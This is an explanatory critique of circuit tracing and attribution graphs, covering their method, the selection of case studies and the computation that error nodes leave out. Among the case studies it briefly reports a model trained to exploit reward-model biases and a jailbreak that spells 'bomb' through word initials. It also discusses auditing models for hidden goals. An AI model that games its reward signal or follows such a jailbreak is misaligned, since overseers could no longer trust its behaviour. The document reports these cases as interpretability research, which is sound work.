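# Skeptical critiques of circuit tracing and attribution graphs

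## How circuit tracing works and what its authors claim for it

Circuit tracing is a method for explaining how a language model arrived at one word of output for one prompt. It produces an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes represent pieces of the model's internal activity and whose arrows show how strongly each piece influenced later ones. People can label many of the nodes, for example as "Texas" or "say a capital". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies neural networks' internal computations as well as their behaviour.

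Researchers at Anthropic introduced circuit tracing in two papers on 27 March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and evaluates it, mostly on a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

### Inside a language model

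A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For example, at the end of "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", attention can bring over information from the position of "Dallas". The second, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), transforms the information at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons.

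Both parts add their result to what is already in the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called normalisation:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Each part of the model only adds to the state, so the final state is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask how large each one was. The model uses the final state to compute a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

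Trying to understand such a network neuron by neuron mostly fails because neurons in language models are typically polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, so that each neuron takes part in many concepts. Barez and colleagues note that superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with more neurons than they need. Researchers have therefore looked for better units than neurons, which they call features. In circuit tracing, a feature is a learned unit that is active on few inputs and often matches a concept a person can name.

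### From the original model to the replacement model

The features come from a transcoder, a second network trained to produce the same output as an MLP when given the same input. The transcoder has far more units than the MLP, and training penalises it for using many of them at once. Dunefsky and colleagues had already built circuits from such features in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), and Ameisen and colleagues describe the core logic of their graphs as essentially the same.

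Their main change was the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A feature's activity is a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream, set to zero if it falls below a threshold. The reconstruction of the MLP output at a given layer is then the sum of what all features at that layer and earlier ones write to it. Training minimises two quantities together:

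loss = reconstruction error + λ × sparsity penalty

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the real MLP outputs and the imitation, summed over layers. The sparsity penalty grows with the number and strength of active features, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction error. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

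The cross-layer design shortens the graphs. Models often amplify the same information in one layer after another, and a single-layer transcoder needs a new feature each time. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", graphs from single-layer transcoders contained a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in the first layer. But training a CLT takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that one for Gemma 2 9B, Google's open 9-billion-parameter model, would take roughly 3,844 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip.

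Once researchers have a CLT, they can build a replacement model by replacing the original model's MLP layers with the CLT's features. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original on about half of the test prompts. Small errors in early layers also feed into later layers and grow.

To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a closer copy of the original model, called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns (how much each position draws on each other position) and normalisation factors, and freeze both at those values in the copy. At every layer and position, they also add back the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction as a constant. If the MLP produced 3.0 in some coordinate and the features account for 2.6, the missing 0.4 goes into an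 error node. An error node feeds other nodes but has no inputs of its own, and nobody can interpret it because it holds whatever the CLT failed to reproduce.

With these corrections, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that one prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the error terms are specific to the input. An exact match also does not show that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to approximating a curve near a point, where the approximation agrees with the curve at that point and drifts away from it elsewhere. They use the term "mechanistic faithfulness" for how far the replacement model works by the same steps as the original.

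Because attention is frozen, the graph can show which information attention carried from an earlier position to a later one, but not why attention went to the earlier position. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the interesting step, which is that attention goes to "Sally" because the word before it was "Aunt". Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) published an extension, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, that explains attention patterns through pairs of features and adds this information to the graphs.

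### Computing the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the logits of the likeliest next tokens. Each feature node belongs to a particular token position, so one feature can appear several times. An edge gives the direct effect of a source node s on a target node t. When the source is a feature, the formula is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

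where a(s) is the activity of the source feature on this prompt and w(s→t) is a linear weight. To obtain the weight, the researchers take everything the source feature writes to the residual stream before the target's layer, follow it along the residual stream and through the frozen attention, and measure how far it points in the direction to which the target feature responds. Effects that pass through other features do not count towards this edge. They appear in the graph as paths of several edges.

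With attention and normalisation frozen and the MLPs gone, nothing nonlinear remains between one feature and the next except the target's own threshold. The total input to a feature is therefore exactly the sum of its incoming edges. Take a "say Austin" feature, with fictitious numbers:

| Source node | Activity | Weight | Edge to "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4.0 | 0.5 | +2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3.0 | 0.4 | +1.2 |
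| a feature for a rival city | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| error node | – | – | +0.4 |
| Total input | | | 3.0 |

If the feature's threshold is 0.8, it is active with a strength of 3.0. The table also yields predictions. Without the "Texas" feature, the input would fall to 1.0, and "say Austin" would stay weakly active. Changing the "Texas" activity from 4.0 to −4.0 would make the edge −2.0 and the total −1.0, which is below the threshold, so "say Austin" would switch off. These predictions hold by construction in the local replacement model, but experiments are needed to test whether they hold in the original model.

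### Pruning, labelling and grouping

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges, so the next step is pruning, the removal of nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and rescale the inputs of each node so that they add up to 1. In the example the absolute values add up to 4.2, and the share of "Texas" is 2.0 / 4.2, or about 0.48. If "say Austin" in turn supplies half of the input to the logit for "Austin", the path from "Texas" through "say Austin" to the output has a strength of 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24. The influence of a node is the sum over all such paths, of any length. With the rescaled edges in a matrix A, this sum is

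B = A + A² + A³ + …

An edge that suppresses its target counts as much here as one that promotes it. By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that carry about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary. They set them by hand to preserve the important paths and keep the graph readable.

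People then label each feature by looking at the passages of text on which it is most active, the output tokens it promotes, and sometimes its neighbours in the graph. Features near the input tend to respond to particular words, and features near the output tend to promote particular words, so both are fairly easy to name. Features in the middle layers are more abstract and harder to name. Anthropic also has an automatic labelling system, but the team generally found human labels more reliable.

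A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, and many of them do similar things. In one example, the 18-layer model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to different spellings and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for this prompt, so the researchers merged the three into one supernode, a group of features under a single label. They did all such grouping by hand, after finding that no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. A later proposal, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), aims to reduce that labour. The simple box-and-arrow diagrams in the two Anthropic papers show supernodes and the connections between them.

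### Testing a graph by intervention

Everything up to this point describes the local replacement model. To find out whether the original model works the same way, the researchers intervene in it. They change the activity of chosen features, usually a whole supernode, and measure the effect on later features and the output. They express the change as a steering factor, the number by which they multiply a feature's normal activity. A factor of 0 removes the feature, a factor of −1 reverses it, and factors above 1 amplify it. They can also switch on features that were inactive on the prompt.

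Because a CLT feature writes to many layers, adding the change separately at each layer could count its effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a method they call constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate once what the MLP outputs in that range would be with the altered feature, hold them at those values, and let the later layers run normally. They usually keep attention patterns frozen here too. In the best-known experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

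### The case studies

The methods paper works through three examples: the "DAG" acronym, the completion of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", and the sum 36+59. Lindsey and colleagues take up the sum again and add nine further cases:

- On the Dallas prompt, the graph contains a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", next to a shortcut that leads straight from "Dallas" to "Austin".
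- In a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the second line begins, and the authors read them as plans for the rhyme.
- When Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the three graphs share features for size and for opposites, and differ in the features that track the language.
- For 36+59, one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out its last digit, and together they give 95.
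- Given the symptoms of a pregnant patient, Haiku suggests asking about visual disturbances, by way of features for preeclampsia, a condition the prompt never names.
- Features for "can't answer" are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them; the authors trace one false answer to a name that was familiar although the model did not know the fact.
- Haiku refuses to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, and the authors connect such refusals to general "harmful request" features that collect input from many specific kinds of harm.
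- One jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training, hides the word "bomb" in the initials of other words; the graph suggests that Haiku assembles the word letter by letter without representing its meaning until it has written it.
- In three mathematical problems the authors compare Haiku's written working with the graph, and find that it matches in one case, that the model apparently guesses in another, and that in the third it works backwards from an answer the user had suggested.
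- Marks and colleagues had trained a model to exploit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training; a feature for those biases was active in all 100 test dialogues, whatever the topic.

### What the authors claim

The two papers make cautious claims about what a graph can establish. Lindsey and colleagues write that because a graph describes the replacement model, it can't support conclusions about the original model with certainty. They use the graph to form hypotheses, which they test by intervening in the original model. When the results agree with the graph, they gain confidence that it has captured something real, though possibly incomplete. They regard effects on the original model's output as the most important evidence.

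They also limit their claims for the case studies, which they call existence proofs, or "concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts". They say they suspect similar mechanisms elsewhere but cannot guarantee them. The case studies are drawn from the method's successes, and it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An existence proof can show that Haiku sometimes goes through an intermediate "Texas" step, but not how often it does so or whether other models do.

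Lindsey and colleagues also describe their findings in bolder terms. They write that Haiku "performs genuine two-step reasoning internally" on the Dallas prompt, that they have "compelling evidence for a planning mechanism" in poems, and that they see signs of primitive "metacognitive" circuits. Much of the later disagreement is about the gap between these claims and the more cautious ones.

Lindsey and colleagues present the method mainly as a tool for exploration. Researchers who already suspect a mechanism can often test for it with simpler tools, but the graphs can reveal mechanisms that no one had guessed. When the method works, they say, an experienced user can identify the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, not counting follow-up tests. They nevertheless call the method a stepping stone and doubt that CLTs are the best long-term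 units for understanding models. They also caution that an audit using the method that found nothing wrong would be only weak evidence that a model was safe, since the method could easily have missed a problem.

Other groups soon adopted the method. In May 2025 Anthropic released open-source tools, including the library *circuit-tracer*, which computes graphs and runs interventions on models that have trained transcoders. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues then published replications and extensions with researchers from Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to a model that handles both images and text, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) proposes a new type of CLT. Barez and colleagues still find few applications of CLTs, which they attribute to the difficulty of training them at scale and the complexity of the analysis.

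### The main objections

Many objections to circuit tracing start from limits stated in the two papers. The published cases were selected from the successful ones. Error nodes and frozen attention leave part of the computation unexplained. The replacement model may reach the original model's output by different steps, and interventions on whole groups of features, often with large steering factors, may be too coarse to reveal the difference. Researchers also make many choices about thresholds, labels and groupings when turning a raw graph into a published diagram, and others might choose differently.

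Other objections are that terms like "planning" and "metacognition" may overstate what the graphs show, that a clear diagram may persuade people more than its evidence warrants, and that journalists may leave out the papers' caveats. Some of these complaints apply well beyond Anthropic's work. Barez and colleagues write that mechanistic interpretability as a whole has problems with selective examples and with explanations that are persuasive but not faithful to the model.

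## How the published case studies were chosen

Lindsey and colleagues say openly that their ten case studies are successes. The charge of cherry-picking is therefore about how much anyone can conclude from those ten successes without knowing how many failures there were, and of what kind.

### What the authors disclose and what they leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say this rate is difficult to quantify precisely. They call the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample shaped by the limitations of our tools" and list kinds of prompt on which the method tends to fail. They also say that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

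The researchers say they first found a case that interested them and then ran follow-up experiments on it. Within each case, they settled the feature labels and groupings before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results. This does not address bias in the choice of case. They also say the graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, but they call this judgment subjective because they neither registered their hypotheses in advance nor ran a blinded comparison.

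Lindsey and colleagues give the figure of a quarter without saying how many prompts they tried, how they came up with them, who judged whether an insight was satisfying, or what rule the judges applied. Without the total, readers cannot tell what share of the successes the paper includes. With 40 prompts, there would be 10 successes and the paper could contain all of them, but with 4,000 there would be 1,000 and it would contain one in a hundred.

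Researchers also choose examples for clarity. In the methods paper, Ameisen and colleagues put "calc:" in front of the sum 36+59 because their 18-layer model does much better with that prefix. They present Haiku's graph instead because its patterns are clearer, and compare the two models in an appendix. They explain both decisions, which are reasonable for teaching, but each makes the published example less like an average prompt.

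The same paper does include tests on randomly sampled text, restricted to tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which filters out trivial predictions. Lindsey and colleagues refer readers to that paper for a more systematic evaluation. But the random sample is used to measure how well the replacement model imitates the original, so it doesn't show how often a person who reads a graph arrives at a correct explanation.

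Some individual results also rest on few examples. In *Planning or Improvisation*, which tests the rhyming result on small open models, Jacopin (2026) points out that the experiment on where steering works in a poem used a single poem. In a separate test on a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues switched on a feature for a new rhyme word, and Haiku ended its line with that word in 70% of cases. If each poem counts once, this figure has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. It also measures how well an injected feature controls the ending, not how often Haiku picks an ending in advance without intervention.

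### Existence, frequency and reliability

A reader might infer from the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph that such steps exist in the model, that they are common, or that circuit tracing usually finds them where they occur. One sound case is enough to show that they exist. Showing that they are common, or that circuit tracing usually finds them, would also require results from the prompts left out of the paper.

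In a hypothetical study, researchers trace 100 prompts and get 25 readable graphs, 20 of which show a mechanism M. M appears in 80% of the readable graphs, but the researchers don't know whether the model uses it on the other 75 prompts. The true share across all 100 prompts could be anywhere from 20%, if the model uses M on none of those 75, to 95%, if it uses M on all of them.

More generally, let r be the share of prompts that give a readable graph and q the share of readable graphs that show M. If the readable graphs are right about M, its true share p satisfies

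r × q ≤ p ≤ r × q + (1 − r)

The distance between the two limits is 1 − r, here 75 percentage points. Tracing 10,000 prompts would not narrow it, because a larger sample reduces random error and leaves the same three quarters unexplained. The method's reliability is just as uncertain:

| Prompts on which the model uses M | Share of readable graphs that show M | Share of M's uses that the method finds |
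|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 80% | 100% |
| 40 of 100 | 80% | 50% |
| 95 of 100 | 80% | 21% |

If the true number is 40, prompts that involve M give a readable graph half the time (20 of 40), and other prompts do so only 8% of the time (5 of 60). A gap like that would not be surprising, because a mechanism with a few distinct steps, each carried by features that people can name, is easier to read in a graph than a computation spread thinly over hundreds of features. Published cases would then over-represent tidy mechanisms, and readers would overestimate how orderly language models are inside.

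Lindsey and colleagues mostly claim only that a mechanism exists, but they sometimes make claims about how common it is. They write that Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps", without giving a count. They also write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception", because almost every prompt they investigated showed several paths. This second claim is safer than the first if it also covers the failed attempts, since a graph can visibly contain many paths even when it is impossible to interpret. For rhyming, they give a rough rate, reporting that they found features for planned words in about half of the poems they looked at.

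### The microscope reply

Lindsey and colleagues anticipate the objection. They compare their method to a microscope, whose usefulness ultimately depends on the discoveries it makes possible, and they consider qualitative investigations the best way to judge a method's value. They call interpretability a pre-paradigmatic field, one that has not yet settled on its basic concepts, and note that many conceptual breakthroughs in biology built on earlier descriptive work. A biologist who reports a new type of cell does not need a random sample of tissue. Similarly, one good counterexample refutes the claim that a language model never takes an intermediate step within a single prediction, however the researcher found it. And if the graphs are mainly a source of hypotheses, a hand-picked case is a good place to get one, provided that someone tests it afterwards.

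This defence is right for existence claims. Results on other prompts have no bearing on whether suppressing the "Texas" features changed Haiku's answer on the Dallas prompt. The researchers also didn't just pick cases that confirmed their expectations. Before they traced the rhyming couplet, they expected the model to improvise, choosing the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

The defence assumes that the individual case is correct, but selection can affect that too. Suppose a team drafts 200 explanations, 100 of them wrong, and each wrong explanation has a one in twenty chance of passing the follow-up experiments. On average, five wrong explanations will pass. If the team publishes the ten most surprising explanations that pass, some of the wrong ones may well be among them, since mistakes are often surprising. The number of attempts therefore matters even for claims that something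 exists, although stricter experiments reduce the problem.

People also came to trust microscopes because others could look at the same specimens. Haiku and its transcoder are proprietary, and Jacopin notes that nobody outside Anthropic has done an end-to-end check of the result on where steering works.

The microscope comparison does not support claims about frequency or reliability. Someone auditing a model for hidden goals needs to know how often the method finds a goal that is there, which a collection of successes cannot show.

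### Studies that count their prompts

Anthropic released tools that let outsiders trace prompts they choose themselves. By the time of the joint review by five organisations, outsiders had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the graph interface. That total would be far more informative if we also knew how many of the graphs their makers could understand.

The review by Lindsey and colleagues describes failures in general terms. The replications reproduced many of the original findings, but the mechanisms in small models were often less "exciting", and in many cases error nodes were so prevalent that researchers could not trace the important circuits. Two of the graphs shown, both from Google's small model Gemma-2-2B, are for prompts similar to those in the original paper. One is about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the other is about the opposite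 of the French word "petit". Repeating a known success in another model is a fair test of whether it carries over to that model, but adds little evidence about how well the method works on other prompts. The reviewers also call attribution graphs "execution traces". A graph can show how a model computes 57+39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds any two numbers. To find a general procedure, researchers usually have to study many related prompts together.

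Several studies from 2026 examine whole sets of prompts. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, wrote 100 questions on the pattern of the Dallas prompt, 50 with a US state as the intermediate step and 50 with a country. They traced all of them in Gemma-2-2B and had a language model label and group the features. The language model produced a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. The researchers examined the other three by hand and found that two graphs contained the right features, which the language model had failed to group, and one did not contain them. Suppressing the groups lowered the probability of the correct answer and amplifying them raised it, including on questions Gemma had got wrong. For this type of question in this model, the intermediate step appears in nearly every graph. The study does not show how much of each answer depends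 on that step and how much on the shortcut from city to capital.

Patel and colleagues then looked for something new and published the numbers at each stage. They collected 1,000 short passages from Wikipedia, filtered to avoid trivial predictions, and had a second language model rate how interesting the resulting graphs were. The researchers read the top 10 and found 2 interesting. In one of them, features for rivers were active as the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the text had not mentioned water. The number of interesting graphs among the 1,000 lies between 2 and 992, because no person read the other 990. The upper end is implausible if the second model's ratings were at all accurate. The two graphs are still hand-picked existence proofs, but readers can see how the researchers picked them.

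*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) shows most clearly how much success depends on the type of question. Birardi and Paulo ran swaps like the one from Texas to California and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. They developed their procedure on state capitals and then applied it unchanged to three other kinds of two-step question in Gemma-2-2B.

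| Question | Pairs | Successful swaps | Swaps with random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a given character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company that makes a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a picture | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These figures are generous because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of features for each pair, searched for a better steering strength when the default failed, and counted the best outcome. They gave the random features a similarly generous search, so the gap between the last two columns is more informative than the success rates. Someone who had seen only the capital-city prompts would expect the method to work about three times in four, and would be badly wrong about painters. Birardi and Paulo cannot tell whether the weaker results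 come from their grouping procedure, the graphs or the transcoder. They wanted to compare their groups with human ones on the state capitals, but the only human-labelled graph available was the one for Dallas.

A large sample can also introduce selection effects. For *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen generated 985 opening lines of couplets on 43 topics and had Qwen-3 models complete them. They traced up to 100 couplets per model, using only those that rhymed. Their results therefore describe successful rhymes, and they note that this filter inflates one of their accuracy figures. Within this sample, they found that even the larger models seldom planned far ahead, so the Haiku example is not a guide to how Qwen-3 models usually write verse.

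In a simpler task from the same study, the models had to choose between "a" and "an" before a word they had not yet written, such as "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen computed a graph for every example and read some of them by hand. They then turned their observations into a fixed rule for recognising a planning feature and applied it to the whole set. With this approach, people can still notice things in individual graphs, as in a case study, and can also report how often the rule is met.

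Jacopin shows how much results can depend on sample size and on the choice of a single feature. An early version of one experiment used one prompt and 20 generated lines per condition, too few to distinguish a rate near zero from anything below 40%. The final version used 8,640 lines. In another test, replacing one injected feature with another changed the measured effect from 3.5 times the baseline to 33,860 times. Even the larger effect raised the target word's probability to only 0.9%, because the baseline was tiny. Jacopin did not reproduce the effect that Anthropic had found at the line break, but the models were far smaller and the features came from a different search procedure, so the result is weak evidence about Haiku. A table of sample sizes shows that some of the experiments still use one prompt for each combination of model and transcoder.

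### What good reporting would contain

A page of counts would answer most of the objections above. For a set of case studies it would include:

- where the prompts came from, and whether the researchers fixed the list before computing any graphs;
- how many prompts they dropped at each stage and why, including those on which the model gave a wrong answer;
- the rule for calling a graph readable, the people who applied it, and how often two of them agreed when working separately;
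- separate totals for graphs that show the mechanism, graphs that show its absence and graphs that settle nothing;
- the probability of the output before and after each intervention, with the same figures for random features;
- the features and steering strengths that the researchers tried and discarded.

Such an account might read as follows, with invented numbers. The researchers wrote 200 two-step questions before tracing any of them. The model answered 150 correctly, and the researchers traced those. Two readers working separately agreed that 60 of the 150 graphs were readable. Of these 60, 48 showed the intermediate step and 12 did not. The other 90 graphs were left undecided, so the model used the step on between 48 and 138 of the 150 questions, or 32% to 92%. The researchers could still print the Dallas graph as an illustration, and readers would know how common such graphs were.

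Simple descriptive statistics also help readers tell whether the graph in a diagram is unusually small. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies circuit tracing to an image-generation model, gives the size of the pruned graphs for all 86 features traced in its experiments. The median is 310 nodes for image features and 493 for text features.

The kind of prompt matters as much as the number of prompts. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) is a forum post about claims by the company Goodfire that single neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. It argues that the choice of texts is crucial to such findings, and proposes testing interpretability methods on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. It also suggests a minimum standard, which is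 that an explanation should be more informative about the model's behaviour than reading the prompt. The same argument applies to attribution graphs. Capital cities, famous books and rhyming couplets are all familiar material, so an auditor could not use a high success rate on them to predict what to expect from an unusual prompt.

The time required is a real obstacle to all this. Reading a graph by hand takes one to two hours, so reading 100 takes 100 to 200 hours. Patel and colleagues estimate that their automated labelling costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and sixty cents for a denser one, though automated labels introduce their own errors. Researchers could log every prompt they trace, with a word or two on the outcome, with almost no extra effort, and then report a count instead of "about a quarter".

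## How much of the computation the graphs leave out

Even a readable graph covers only part of what the model did on a prompt. Whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce goes into error nodes. The graph includes attention patterns as fixed quantities and does not show how they arose, and it omits inactive features. Ameisen and colleagues measured the reconstruction error on randomly drawn text. For the other two omissions, they describe prompts where their graphs miss the interesting step.

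### Two scores for the same graph

Tracing stops at an error node, even though the model computed the node's contents from the prompt. If half of the input to "say Austin" came from an error node, a researcher could follow the other half back to "Texas" and "Dallas" but could not tell what the error node contained. It might be noise or a second route by which the model identified the state.

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both scores build on two matrices from the pruning step: A, which holds each node's rescaled inputs in one row, and B, which adds up the strengths of all paths. B has a closed form:

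B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. Multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels every term except I, which gives the formula. The sum is finite because edges run only from earlier to later layers, so every path ends. The blog post *One Nonlinearity Left* checks this on a toy network with eight layers, where the eighth power of A is zero.

Followed backwards from the output, every path ends either at a token of the prompt or at an error node, since only these have no inputs. The replacement score is the share that ends at tokens:

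replacement score = token influence / (token influence + error influence)

The completeness score is based on single steps. For each node that has inputs, it takes the share of those inputs that comes from features or tokens. It then averages these shares, weighting each node by its influence on the output and giving the output itself a weight of 1.

A toy graph with one feature, F, shows how far apart the two scores can be:

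| Target | Source | Share of the target's input |
|---|---|---|
| Output | F | 0.8 |
| Output | error node | 0.2 |
| F | token | 0.5 |
| F | another error node | 0.5 |

The token reaches the output only through F, so its influence is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The error nodes have an influence of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The replacement score is therefore 0.40. For completeness, the output has a share of 0.8 and a weight of 1, and F has a share of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8:

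completeness score = (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 1.2 / 1.8 ≈ 0.67

Features and tokens account for two thirds of the graph by the completeness score and well under half by the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues explain that completeness gives "partial credit", while the replacement score rewards complete explanations. The completeness score also depends on which nodes are averaged. It would rise to 0.79 if the average included tokens and error nodes and treated them as fully explained because they have no unexplained inputs.

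The completeness and replacement scores move further apart as paths get longer. In a chain of d steps where every node gets a fraction e of its input from error nodes, the completeness score is 1 − e at any length, but the replacement score is (1 − e)^d. With e = 0.2, the completeness score stays at 0.80, while the replacement score falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

### The 2025 measurements

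The random passages that Ameisen and colleagues used, limited to tokens that the 18-layer model predicted correctly but not too confidently, came from the Pile, a public collection of texts, without its books. Because graphs are expensive to compute, they used 260 passages for the graph scores. Their main figures come from several different tests:

| Measure | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Same top token as the original model | 50% | 18-layer model, CLT with 10 million features, filtered random tokens, no error correction |
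| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 18-layer model, 10 million features, 88 active per token |
| Reconstruction error | 21.7% | Haiku, 30 million features, 235 active per token |
| Replacement and completeness scores | 0.61 and 0.80 | one example graph, CLT |
| Replacement and completeness scores | 0.37 and 0.78 | the same prompt, single-layer transcoders |
| Completeness score after default pruning | 0.70 | another example graph, 55 nodes left |

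The test behind the 50% figure left out confident predictions, which makes it harder, and the model's mistakes, which probably makes it easier. The figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text. It also does not mean that half of all graphs are wrong, or that the average graph explains half of the computation, because the graphs describe the local replacement model, whose output always matches the original model's.

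The reconstruction errors are averages over all layers. If they are normalised in the usual way, as a ratio of squared lengths, an error of 21.7% means that the missing part is typically about 47% as long as the MLP output, because the square root of 0.217 is 0.47. For the 18-layer model, the missing part is 34% as long. Some of the missing part may have no effect on the next token, so the error alone is a weak measure of how well a graph explains an answer.

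The scores of 0.61 and 0.80 are for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". This prompt and the acronym prompt that scored 0.70 come from a hand-made list that the researchers used while developing the method. For the random passages, they plot average scores by type and size of transcoder. The largest gain came from replacing single-layer transcoders with CLTs. Adding features also raised the scores considerably, with diminishing returns.

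The CLT's higher replacement score seems to come mostly from shorter paths, and much less from smaller errors at each step. On a prompt with an analogy about capitals, the average path from token to output was 2.3 steps long with the CLT and 3.7 with single-layer transcoders. Putting these lengths and the completeness scores from the "telephone" prompt into the chain formula gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for single-layer transcoders, close to the measured replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The calculation is rough, since it mixes two prompts and treats each graph as a single chain, but it fits the fact that completeness hardly differs between the two types. It doesn't show whether the original model takes the same short paths.

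Pruning leaves out more of the computation. In the pruned graph with 55 nodes, removed nodes count as errors, and 30% of the weighted input comes from them or from the original error nodes. Researchers choose the pruning threshold, and a looser one kept 236 nodes and raised completeness to 0.87. Some studies also leave out features before pruning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen computed edges for only the 7,500 most influential features, because larger graphs are hard to fit in memory.

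None of these numbers applies to the box-and-arrow diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the output those diagrams account for, explaining that they often omit necessary but "boring" parts, such as features indicating that the prompt is a maths problem. Omitting these is sensible in a diagram, but readers can't tell whether the boxes account for most of the influence on the output or a small part of it.

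Neuronpedia has since adapted both scores to hand-grouped diagrams. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* defines them so that only influence that passes through grouped features counts as explained. Suppose F in the toy graph were two features that supplied 0.5 and 0.3 of the output's input, and each got half of its own input from the token. A diagram with only the larger feature would have a replacement score of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the full graph.

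### Is a share of influence a share of the computation?

Replacement scores ignore the signs of the edges, which is one reason a score of 0.61 does not mean that 61% of the computation is explained. Suppose a feature receives +5 from one feature, −5 from another and +1 from an error node. Features supply 10 of the 11 units of input by absolute value, or 91%, but their contributions cancel out, and the net input of 1 equals the error node's contribution. If the two large inputs came from error nodes and the small one from a feature, the score for this step would be 9%, although the feature's contribution would equal the entire net input.

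Thresholds cause a similar problem. A feature might have a threshold of 0.8 and a total input of 1.0, of which an error node supplies 0.3. The error node's share is 30%, but without it the input would be 0.7 and the feature would switch off. In another graph, an error node with the same share might not affect whether a feature is active.

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether a feature's influence predicts the effect of removing it. On 20 prompts, they removed each feature in turn and measured how much the original model's output distribution changed. Influence predicted the change best, followed by the strength of the feature's direct edge to the output and then by the feature's activity. They also compared one feature's influence on another with how much removing the first changed the second's activity, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 means identical orderings and 0 means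 unrelated ones. These results are a good reason to use influence to decide which nodes to examine first. They do not show that a node with twice the influence has twice the effect, and they concern features, not the unexplained remainder.

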